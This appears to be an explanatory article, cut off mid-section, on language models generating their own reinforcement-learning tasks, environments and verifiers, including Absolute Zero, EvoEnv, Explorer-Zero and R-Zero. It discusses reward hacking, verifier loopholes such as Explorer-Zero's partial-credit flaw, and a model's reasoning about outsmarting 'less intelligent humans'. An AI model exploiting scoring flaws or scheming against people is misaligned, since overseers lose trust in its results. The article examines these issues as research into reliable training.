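# Automated generation of training tasks and environments by language models

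## What a training environment is and who builds it

Automated environment generation is the use of language models to write the tasks on which language models train. Each task includes instructions, the software in which a model carries them out, and a program that scores the result. The tasks are used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, date the current wave of such training to OpenAI's o1 model and its mathematics and coding problems. Laboratories have since extended it to web browsing, office software and longer programming jobs, all of which need new tasks. Companies pay people to build many of these tasks. It is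 unclear how much of this work models can take over, and whether models trained on the resulting tasks would inherit the blind spots of the models that wrote them.

### A repository with a failing test

A training environment for fixing a bug in a code repository, for example, contains a copy of the project from just before its maintainers fixed the bug, along with the operating system and libraries the project needs. The model reads a description of the bug, opens files, runs commands and edits code. When it stops, a program runs the tests that failed before the maintainers' fix and should now pass, and the tests that passed before and should still pass. *SWE-World* (2026) gives the usual rule for the reward, which is 1 if all of these tests pass and 0 otherwise.

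The environment is the software that the model acts in, with its starting state and the actions it allows. Here it consists of the files, the terminal and the installed libraries. A task is one instruction inside that environment, together with a verifier that scores the attempt. The verifier here is a test run, but it can also be a language model that applies a rubric. A rollout is one complete attempt, and the pass rate is the share of a model's rollouts that the verifier accepts. As a less technical example, Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and the verifier checks the final answer.

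Somebody also has to show that the task is solvable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, describes an automatic check. DeepSeek collected millions of pairs of bug reports and human fixes from GitHub and had an agent install each project. The laboratory kept an environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before. The human fix thus serves as a reference solution, a known answer that proves the task can be done.

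### What counts as one environment

Few people in the field use the word "environment" in the same way. In traditional reinforcement learning, the environment includes the reward function, so the verifier is part of the environment and a task is just a starting state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) follows that tradition and defines an environment by its states, actions, transitions, observations and rewards. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes everything outside the agent, even the activities of users and other agents. *Environments*, a page in NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Gym software, includes the whole set of tasks and the harness (the program that calls the model in a loop and routes its use of tools). In the Harbor framework, by contrast, each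 task contains its own environment. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains that a Harbor task consists of an instruction, a sandbox image and a verifier.

The definition of an environment matters because developers report how many they have built. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports 4,578 executable environments drawn from 10 repositories. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offers similar material from 11 repositories but counts 2,438 tasks. DeepSeek's 1,827 fully synthetic environments contain 4,417 tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026), a pipeline that generates simulated applications, produced 1,000 environments but uses 1,024 environment "instances" at each training step, where an instance appears to mean a running copy. The Chinese laboratory MiniMax reports "hundreds of thousands" of environments, made from most of the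 tasks and workspaces in its own company, but does not define the unit. That figure could describe hundreds of thousands of bugs in far fewer projects, or something much richer, so it can't be compared with DeepSeek's 1,827.

### Who builds them

Much of the supply of hand-built environments, whose tasks and verifier people designed and checked, comes from outside the laboratories. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* lists Fleet, Mechanize, Habitat and several other start-ups that build working replicas of products such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. Older data companies that used to sell human labels have moved into the same business. One of them, Mercor, bought the environment maker Deeptune in July 2026, according to Riley's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Customers of data companies in China also now ask for tasks, environments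 and verifiers instead of labels, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). The market looks concentrated, as Lawfare cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75 percent of it.

Laboratories also build environments in-house, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret. They work with companies whose software they want their models to operate, too. One founder told Barber and Denain that in-house work had grown substantially. Another told them that vendors mainly offer staff, since they can put people on a project faster than a laboratory could hire.

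### From eight attempts to an update

A score on its own does not tell a training algorithm what to change. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, gets its signal by comparing several rollouts of the same task. For each rollout i with reward rᵢ it computes an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. The update makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

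Suppose the model attempts the repository bug eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each failure −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update, although its rollouts take as much compute to generate as any others.

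| Successes out of 8 | Reward variance | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Sum of advantage sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.19 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 0.11 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Such dead groups are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any training. On 51.4% of the problems, the model's eight answers were either all right or all wrong.

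A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the variance column gives p − p² = p(1 − p) for a task with pass rate p. This equals ¼ − (p − ½)², so it peaks at a pass rate of one half and falls to zero at both ends. The number of pairs of one success and one failure in a group of eight follows the same pattern: 16 pairs with four successes, 12 with two, 7 with one. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four measures of the signal, including this count and the chance that a group has mixed results, and all four peak at one half.

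Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) derived the same expression from theory in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model and the best policy it could reach on a task is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where β is the penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. They state this lower bound for every β, but at p = ½ and β = 1 the exact distance is 0.120, slightly below the stated bound of 0.125. The expression does hold as an approximation for large β.

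The pass rate does not have to be very close to one half, however. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) points out that GRPO's division by σ flattens the curve, so the size of the update varies with √(p(1 − p)). In the table, a group with a single success still produces an update about two thirds of the maximum size. The bigger problem with hard tasks is that a group often contains no successes. At a pass rate of 2%, this happens in about 85% of groups of eight.

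A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it and changes as the model learns. During training, a useful task can become too easy to teach the model anything, and a task that seemed too hard can become solvable. Koyluoglu tested a method that kept re-estimating, during training, which difficulty levels gave mixed results. It raised accuracy on problems held out of training from 37.5% to 42.9%, while uniform sampling reached 41.6%. Selecting problems once, before training, recovered only half to two thirds of the difference between the two. The absolute gain is small, but it required no extra rollouts. Practitioners use rougher rules of the same kind. Some of those interviewed by Barber and Denain want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

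A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful for training as the model learns to solve them. A generator that can produce harder tasks on demand would have an advantage even if hand-built tasks were free.

### Training on successes only

Some systems skip the comparison between rollouts and use supervised fine-tuning on successful ones instead. A model attempts the tasks, the verifier selects the attempts that pass, and either the same model or a different one is trained to reproduce them token by token. R2E-Gym ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its environments, kept 3,321 successful rollouts from 2,048 tasks, and trained Qwen models to imitate them. Zhu and colleagues note that "rejection sampling" can mean this practice or the practice of dropping groups of rollouts that all pass or all fail during reinforcement learning.

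In the example with two successes out of eight, fine-tuning would train on the two successes and discard the six failures, which under GRPO account for half of the total advantage. If all eight attempts succeed, GRPO provides no training signal, while fine-tuning gains eight examples. If none succeed, neither method has anything to learn from unless a stronger model can supply a solution. Fine-tuning therefore does not require carefully balanced task difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that it suits cases where good rollouts are easy to produce but a reliable verifier is hard to get. A founder added that laboratories behind the frontier tend to favour it because large reinforcement learning systems are difficult to run.

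Fine-tuning on filtered rollouts and reinforcement learning test a generated environment differently. If the rollouts for fine-tuning come from a stronger teacher, an improvement may owe more to the teacher than to the environment. Fine-tuning is also less demanding of the verifier, which only filters a fixed set of attempts. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates move the model towards whatever the verifier accepts, including attempts it accepts by mistake. A good fine-tuning result is therefore weak evidence that a generated verifier would be reliable enough for reinforcement learning.

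### What a model can generate

The most limited form of generation adds tasks to an environment that already exists. DeepSeek's 50,275 search tasks, for example, use real web search, but agents wrote the questions. One agent explores an obscure subject and writes a question with its answer, several others try to answer it, and another checks all the answers by searching. DeepSeek keeps a question only if this check shows that the reference answer is right and every attempted answer is wrong.

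A model can also build the environment itself, as an agent did for DeepSeek's synthetic environments. Given a category such as trip planning, the agent collects data from the internet into a database and writes tools for querying it. It then proposes a simple task and writes one function that solves it with those tools and another that verifies the result. If the solution fails verification, the agent edits either function until the solution passes, and then makes the task harder. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. These checks catch broken code and impossible tasks, but they are less likely to catch a misreading of the task, because the same agent wrote the instruction, the solution and the verifier and could repeat the mistake in all three.

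The verifier in that pipeline is a program that runs, but SWE-World uses a language model instead. The model reads the changed code, the human fix and the tests, predicts which tests would pass, and sets the reward without running anything.

The last part to generate is the order of difficulty. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a model write small Python programs that each produce puzzles at five levels of difficulty. One program fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the path from corner to corner with the lowest total. Higher levels use larger grids, and the program's verifier computes the true minimum. The researchers then used a statistical test to remove programs whose higher levels did not lower the solve rate. Huang and colleagues describe systems that adjust difficulty during training according to the learner's success rate.

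### Three versions of the question

The idea that generation makes hand-built environments irrelevant can mean several things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The mildest view of automated generation is that it makes environments cheap. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for a hand-built task, while the main expense of a generation pipeline is computation. On this view, the number of environments matters as much as before, and laboratories can afford more of them.

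A stronger version of this claim is that the number becomes meaningless, because one generator can produce unlimited tasks. That may be true of the number of tasks, but the number of distinct environments may still be meaningful. The grid program can produce any number of grids, and He and colleagues stopped at 16,000 training puzzles from 418 environments largely to match earlier work and fit their computing budget. In their experiments, spreading the same number of puzzles over more environments improved the results substantially.

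The last version is that generation moves the scarcity to seeds and trustworthy verifiers. A seed is the material a generator starts from. He et al. began with about 100 keywords, some of which a model derived from existing benchmark problems and some of which the researchers added by hand. DeepSeek's repository tasks start from bugs that people reported and fixed. As for verifiers, Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking (earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task) above every other quality. But Li et al. report in their survey that methods for checking the correctness of generated environments are well established, while measures of diversity, complexity and realism remain under-researched. If they are right, good seeds will run short before good verifiers do.

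These versions lead to different expectations. If the number of environments has become meaningless, adding new ones should stop helping once a generator is running. If seeds are now the scarce input, gains should level off when the seeds stay the same, however many tasks the generator produces. If verifiers are, a model's rewards on generated tasks should rise without a matching rise in its scores on tests that someone else wrote.

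## Absolute Zero and code puzzles a model sets itself

Systems that invent their own training tasks are older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) repeatedly searched for the simplest problem its solver could not yet solve. POET (Rui Wang and colleagues, 2019) generated increasingly complex environments along with solutions to them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. A single model writes puzzles about short Python programs as the proposer and answers them as the solver. Nobody supplies puzzles or answers, and only the Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, checks the model's work.

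### One program, three puzzles

Each puzzle is built on a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The kind of puzzle depends on which of the three is hidden. The function below, based on an example in *Absolute Zero*, sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies the smallest by n, the next by n − 1, and so on, then adds up the products.

```python
def f(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
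    n = len(xs)
    return sum(x * (n - k) for k, x in enumerate(xs))
```

For the input [3, 1, 4, 2], the result is 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 20.

| Puzzle | What the solver receives | What it must produce | When the interpreter accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [3, 1, 4, 2] | The output | The answer equals 20 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 20 | An input | The program returns 20 for that input |
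| Induction | Pairs such as [1, 2, 2, 3] → 17 and [5] → 5, and a short message | A program | The new program gives the right output for every pair, including hidden ones |

An abduction puzzle can have many correct answers, so the interpreter runs the program on the proposed input instead of comparing that input with the original. Here the list [20] would pass, since the program multiplies a single number by 1, but this answer avoids nearly all of the arithmetic that makes the puzzle interesting.

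For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier puzzle and writes ten inputs and a message to the solver. The solver sees the message and half of the input–output pairs. The hidden half makes it harder to pass with a program that just lists the visible answers. Zhao and colleagues put no restrictions on the message, and in this example it describes the whole calculation, so the solver mostly has to translate English into Python.

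### How the interpreter validates a puzzle

The proposer writes a program and an input but not the output. The interpreter runs the program on that input, and the result becomes the correct answer. The answer key therefore can't contain a mistake, which is an advantage over asking a model to write both a question and its answer.

A puzzle has to pass three checks before it goes to the solver. The program must run without an error and return something. It must not use forbidden modules, such as those for random numbers, dates or operating system access. It must also return the same output when the interpreter runs it again. Matching outputs from two runs don't guarantee that a program is deterministic, but Zhao and colleagues stopped at two to save computation.

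The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If r̄ is the share of successful attempts, then

reward = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

A puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts has r̄ = 0.25, so the proposer gets a reward of 0.75. The reward would be 0.875 for one success in eight and 0.125 for seven, although the solver's rewards have the same variance in both cases and it can learn about as much from either puzzle. The formula favours the harder puzzle, which will stay useful for longer as the solver improves.

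The proposer's expected reward is highest for puzzles with a true pass rate of about 26%. It is lower for nearly impossible puzzles because eight attempts at one often produce no success, and then the proposer gets no reward. For a puzzle with a true pass rate of p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

### Training and results

Zhao and colleagues' main experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and its coding variant. The only seed they supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged, and they report that the model could have started without it. Before training, the model wrote an initial stock of valid puzzles. Each later prompt to propose a deduction or abduction puzzle included six earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different. Training updated the model on both proposing and solving. The algorithm resembles GRPO but computes a separate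 mean and standard deviation for each of the six combinations of role and puzzle type.

The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage. Qwen had already trained on a large amount of human text and code, and Zhao and colleagues wrote the prompts that describe a good puzzle.

Absolute Zero tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which consists of the puzzles used in training. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

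| Model | Starting point | Curated training examples | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
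| CodeR1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

The coder version of Absolute Zero has the best overall score of the 7B models compared, 1.8 points ahead of Open-Reasoner-Zero. Its lead in coding is 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much. In mathematics it is well behind the best model trained on human mathematics problems, which scored 45.8. When both methods start from plain Qwen2.5-7B, training on human data gives a higher overall score, 48.6 compared with 46.8.

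The more surprising result is that training on code puzzles improved mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report that their self-play models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics on average, while models trained on curated coding data gained only 0.65. Most of those coding models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though, which already scored 37.0 and had less to gain. The fairer comparison is with the two AceCoder models that started from the same coder model as one of the self-play models. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so the advantage of self-play is still large.

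It is less clear what the model learned. Alibaba's Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 46.7 overall, almost the same as the model trained by self-play from the same base. Some of the gain from self-play may come from learning to work through a problem and state an answer properly, which ordinary instruction training also teaches.

Larger coder models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points for the 3B model, 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for the 14B. Meta's weaker Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 from training on human mathematics problems. This suggests that self-play depends heavily on the model's prior knowledge.

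### How much the proposer contributed

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using only the plain 7B model, and found that variety in the puzzles mattered. The full system had an overall score of 46.8. Training on deduction puzzles alone lowered it to 43.3. Removing only induction puzzles lowered it to 43.8, as did replacing the six changing examples in the proposer's prompt with a fixed prompt.

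Training the proposer mattered less. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only on solving puzzles, it reached 45.4, which is 5.6 of the 7.0 points that the full system gained. The reward formula is the most distinctive part of Absolute Zero, but most of the benefit came from practising on puzzles the model could already write when asked.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also recorded some disturbing reasoning in the Llama version, which they called an "uh-oh moment". At step 132 the model wrote a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function and stated that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

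In context, the passage is less alarming than it sounds, because it reads as a plan for a new puzzle. The model had been prompted to write something like an I.Q. test for a "test subject", and its reward was higher when the solver failed more often. It seems to have restated this assignment in grandiose terms. Still, Zhao and colleagues saw several worrying passages from this model, and nothing in the reward discouraged such passages, because the interpreter only ran the code that followed. They concluded that such systems still need human oversight even if people no longer write the tasks.

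### From single puzzles to reusable environments

An Absolute Zero puzzle is a single program with particular inputs. A model could instead write a program that produces any number of puzzles and scores the answers. Checks on that program would cover every puzzle it produces, and raising a difficulty setting could keep the program useful as the solver improves.

ReSyn, the pipeline that generated the grid puzzles described earlier, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write eight environments for each seed keyword, and about half survived the filters. In one filter, Sonnet read the code and kept an environment if the verifier could check an answer without a stored solution, or if a computer could solve the task much more easily than a person working by hand. Sonnet also looked for ambiguous questions and loopholes. Environments that failed could be revised once.

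Training on these puzzles raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 65.9 to 75.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, and from 9.8 to 14.0 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The first result needs some caution because He and colleagues took part of their keyword list from BIG-Bench Hard, though none of it from AIME. Training with code-based verifiers improved the BIG-Bench Hard score by 14% in relative terms, compared with 4% for the usual alternative of training on answers that a model writes without code.

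In ReSyn, a stronger model wrote the environments for a weaker one, so it is not self-play. *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoEnv, a system in which the model in training writes its own environments. EvoEnv starts from ten small environments, four adapted from a competitive-programming archive and six written from scratch. They cover tasks such as sorting, finding the bridges in a graph, and packing a knapsack. The model sees examples from this pool and writes new environments in the same format. Each has code to generate a problem and its reference answer, turn the problem into text, and score a response. *Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments* describes another 2026 system in which a single model designs environments and solves them.

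### Solve–verify asymmetry

In EvoEnv, a model learns from problems it wrote itself. This depends on what Shi and colleagues call solve–verify asymmetry, meaning that a model can write a reliable checker for problems it can't reliably solve. *RLVE* (2025) had already used the same principle in environments that people built by hand.

The asymmetry takes two forms. In the first, a short program can solve the problem, but reasoning through it in words is laborious. A model can write a correct sorting or shortest-path routine in a few lines and still make mistakes when following the same steps in text on a large example. The model gets the answer key by running the code.

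In the second form, the problem is hard to solve, even for a program, but easy to check. Shi and colleagues' example is the subset-sum problem, which asks for numbers from a list that add up to a target. The environment first picks a few numbers and uses their sum as the target, so a solution must exist. It then adds other numbers and shuffles the list. For the list 3, 4, 8, 10, 13 and the target 21, it might have first picked 8 and 13. The verifier would also accept 3, 8 and 10, because it only checks that the numbers come from the list and add up to the target.

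Some of these puzzles are easy even though the general problem is hard in theory. The paper's sample code draws numbers from 1 to 50 and lengthens the list as the difficulty setting rises. At setting 3, the list has 20 numbers and about a million subsets, so a target near the middle of the range has thousands of correct answers. A longer list can thus make the puzzle easier. EvoEnv measures a model's actual pass rate, which is a better guide to difficulty than the type of problem.

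A new EvoEnv environment first goes through automatic tests. The code must run, produce the same problem from the same random seed, vary its problems, accept its own reference answer and reject damaged answers. The model then reads the code three times looking for errors, and one objection is enough to exclude the environment. The solver tries eight problems and must get at least one right and at least one wrong. Finally, the environment must not be too similar to those already accepted.

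The reward for writing environments is highest at a pass rate of 30%, close to the 26% that Absolute Zero's formula favours on average. Shi and colleagues chose a target below 50% because the solver soon outgrows easier environments. They also left the code reviewer's verdict out of this reward to avoid training the model to write code that merely persuades the reviewer.

### Generated environments against hand-built ones

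Shi and colleagues trained three models for 100 steps and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics, one in science and one in coding. They compared EvoEnv with two fixed collections, one of about 17,000 public mathematics problems and the other the hand-built set from *RLVE*.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
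| Public mathematics problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Hand-built environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

Shi and colleagues put the most emphasis on the result for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, because that model was already strong. Both fixed collections made it worse, while EvoEnv raised its average from 72.4 to 74.8. They argue that a capable model soon learns all it can from a fixed collection, and that further training then harms it.

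The gain of 2.4 points is modest, and about 60% of it comes from three benchmarks that Shi and colleagues ran only once. The average gain on the five they ran 16 times each is about 1.5 points, with no improvement on two. The losses from the fixed collections are much larger, but a model that loses 7.6 points after 100 steps on ordinary mathematics problems may have had unsuitable training settings. The comparison can't separate that possibility from a shortage of useful problems.

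The experiment shows that a small model can write environments at least as useful to it as a hand-built set, for short problems with definite answers and over a short run. It does not show how useful hand-built environments are in general. They helped the Instruct model a little, and the experiment covers only models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and does not include software that an agent acts in over many steps.

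A separate test on the Instruct model supports this. Shi and colleagues measured its accuracy on 50 hand-built environments kept out of training. EvoEnv raised accuracy from 72.4% to 80.4%, while training on a fixed set left it near 72%. Meanwhile, the model's average score on its own training problems fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the environments were getting harder. If the model had learned to exploit a flawed verifier, its training scores would more likely have risen while its accuracy on the held-out environments stayed flat.

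The seeds may be a tighter limit. EvoEnv accepted 840 environments in 100 steps, but 68% of them involved number theory, and names such as "SubsetCycleGCD_PrimeChain" suggest that many were new combinations of familiar parts. The 840 contained 45 distinct types by Shi and colleagues' measure of structure. Variety did affect the results, as removing the reward for novelty reduced the average gain on seven of the benchmarks from 2.4 points to 0.6. A run of 100 steps is too short to show whether new types would run out.

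### What running the code cannot show

In Absolute Zero's deduction and abduction puzzles, the solver sees the program itself, so there is no separate description that could be wrong. In one abduction example, the proposer planned a function that would rearrange a jumbled list into a matrix, but the function it wrote ignores the numbers in the list and uses only its length. This doesn't affect the scoring, because the solver has to work out what the code actually does. Induction puzzles hide the program, however, and nothing checks that the proposer's message describes it correctly.

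Generators like ReSyn and EvoEnv describe the coded problem to the solver in English, and that description can be wrong. Suppose the description specifies the shortest route, but the code always takes the shortest next step and returns a longer route. The program runs, gives consistent results and accepts its own reference answer, while a solver that finds the shortest route scores zero. An interpreter can't detect this error by itself because running the code shows only what the code does, so a person or model has to compare the code with the description.

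Such errors are common. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, 79 environments that had passed every automatic test, and it judged 35 to have bugs. Some used a shortcut instead of finding the true optimum, and others treated a number as prime when it wasn't.

The small model's own three-reading review caught 30 of the buggy environments, missed about four, and rejected five that GPT-5.4 considered correct. If GPT-5.4 was right, roughly one in eleven of the environments that passed review still had a bug. A single reading would have caught only 12. Shi and colleagues argue that the pass-rate test removes many of the remaining errors, but it excludes only environments that the solver always passes or always fails, so one with a subtle error could easily be kept.

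The interpreter also does not check the reasoning behind an answer. In the induction example from *Absolute Zero*, the model gets sums wrong and wrongly concludes that some of the given outputs are mistaken, but its final program is correct and would earn the full reward. The interpreter cannot determine whether a puzzle is worth learning from, either. The pass rate is a rough substitute, since a puzzle can be difficult only because its code is needlessly complicated.

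Tests are also limited to the inputs that someone chose, so an induction answer can match all ten pairs and still fail on an eleventh.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker can remove that last limit. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used Verus, which checks mathematical proofs about programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs a function may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the function and a proof that it meets the specification. If Verus accepts the proof, the function meets the specification for every permitted input.

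Verus is sound but not complete, meaning that it never accepts a program that violates its specification but sometimes rejects one that satisfies it. GRPO would make the model less likely to produce correct answers that Verus had rejected, so Wilf and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on accepted answers and discarded the rest.

They began with 274 specifications from human-written problems and a 3-billion-parameter model. On 78 separate problems, fine-tuning on the original specifications alone gave a first-attempt success rate of 11.0%, and adding self-play raised it to 25.3%. The rate fell to 11.3% when they trained on every answer without checking proofs, so practically all of the benefit from self-play depended on the proof checker.

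Generating more problems from the same seeds also kept improving results. In experiments that began with the test set's own specifications, but none of its solutions, increasing the number of proposals per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the success rate from 59.5% to 74.3%. Generating a total of 1,000 proposals in five rounds instead of one, and updating the model after each round, raised the success rate from 21.0% to 42.3%. These results suggest that a fixed set of seeds does not quickly stop yielding useful problems, at least at this scale.

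However, only roughly a fifth of the proposer's output was usable, because fewer than half of its specifications were new and fewer than half of the new ones were valid. The proposer also had little control over difficulty. The solver's average pass rate was 55% on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard, and the pass rates of the two groups overlapped widely.

A proof also doesn't show that the specification is a good one. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Verus would correctly accept the proof. Wilf and colleagues filter out malformed specifications, but a weak specification can still be well formed. Using proofs instead of tests therefore moves the gap between what somebody meant and what is checked from the tests to the specification.

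### Longer tasks

These systems all use problems that a solver can answer in one response. In an environment with apps, files or objects, a proposer often can't tell from the start which tasks are possible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the proposer carry out a task before setting it.

The proposer explores the environment, declares what it intends to do, and does it. In a simulated kitchen, it might wash an apple and put it in the fridge. The system saves the state of the environment after each subtask and at the end, and the proposer writes an instruction that describes the result. The solver then starts from the same initial state with only the instruction, and succeeds if its final state matches the proposer's. The proposer's actions prove that the task is possible, much as a human bug fix does for a repository task.

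The saved states also allow partial credit. A solver that washes the apple but never reaches the fridge has completed one of two subtasks and earns 0.5. When every attempt in a group fails, as often happens on long tasks, partial credit still gives higher scores to the attempts that got further.

The formula has a loophole, though, because a solver earns credit for a saved state if it reaches that state at any point. It could put the clean apple in the fridge, take it out again, and still earn credit for both subtasks. That credit adds up to 1, the same reward as for finishing the task.

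Liu and colleagues measured success with the human-written checks that come with their three benchmarks, so this loophole can't have inflated their results. The benchmarks were two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science experiments), and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps.

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
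| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Human-written tasks remained better in all three, but on AppWorld the difference was about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. Training on both worked best, although the models trained this way also had 200 more training steps. On AppWorld, the score was 29.5 when the proposer wrote tasks without acting first, 45.8 when it acted first, and 59.7 when subtasks were also added.

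Explorer-Zero replaces the people who write tasks and checks, which can be substantial work. Liu and colleagues note that the makers of AppWorld spent five months on theirs. But people still built the apps, the simulated kitchen and the rules for deciding when two states match. The results are evidence that one hand-built environment can supply many more tasks than its makers wrote, which makes a good environment more valuable.

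The saved states leave the same gap as the other checks. An automatic filter requires every app or object named in the instruction to appear in the proposer's actions, but it doesn't test whether the instruction describes the result accurately. Liu and colleagues add that their checks measure whether a task is complete, not whether it is safe or appropriate. If a proposer deletes a user's files and writes an instruction that correctly describes this, the solver earns full reward for deleting them too.

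## R-Zero and questions with no outside check

An interpreter or a proof checker can confirm an answer without relying on the model that gave it, but most questions can't be checked by such a program. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without one. They started from two copies of the same model, trained one to write mathematics questions in English and the other to answer them, and treated the second copy's most common answer to each question as correct. Huang claimed in VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* that this method "entirely bypasses the fundamental bottleneck" of finding, labelling and curating data. R-Zero can write as many questions as anyone wants, but its gains stop after a few rounds.

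### How a vote becomes a label

The prompt asks the proposer for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and a is the share of the ten answers that match it. The proposer's reward is

reward = max(0, 1 − 2|a − ½| − c/B),

where B is the number of questions in the batch and c is the size of the group of similar questions to which this one belongs. A badly formatted question earns nothing.

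Leaving aside repetition, the reward is 1 when five of the ten answers match, 0.6 when three or seven match, and 0 when all ten do. It peaks at one half, the pass rate that gives the strongest training signal. However, the share of matching answers isn't the same as the pass rate, because a solver can repeatedly give the same wrong answer, or give different answers because the question makes no sense.

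The term c/B penalizes repetition. R-Zero groups questions by their BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share. In a batch of 128, each of 32 near-copies would lose 0.25, while a question unlike any other would lose less than 0.01. R-Zero compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch.

After five updates, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver again answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question if three to seven of the answers match. This removes easy questions and many confusing ones whose answers vary widely. The solver then trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. Then the cycle starts again.

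Removing either safeguard lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score, from 49.1 to 47.4 without the filter and to 45.8 without the repetition penalty.

### When the majority is wrong

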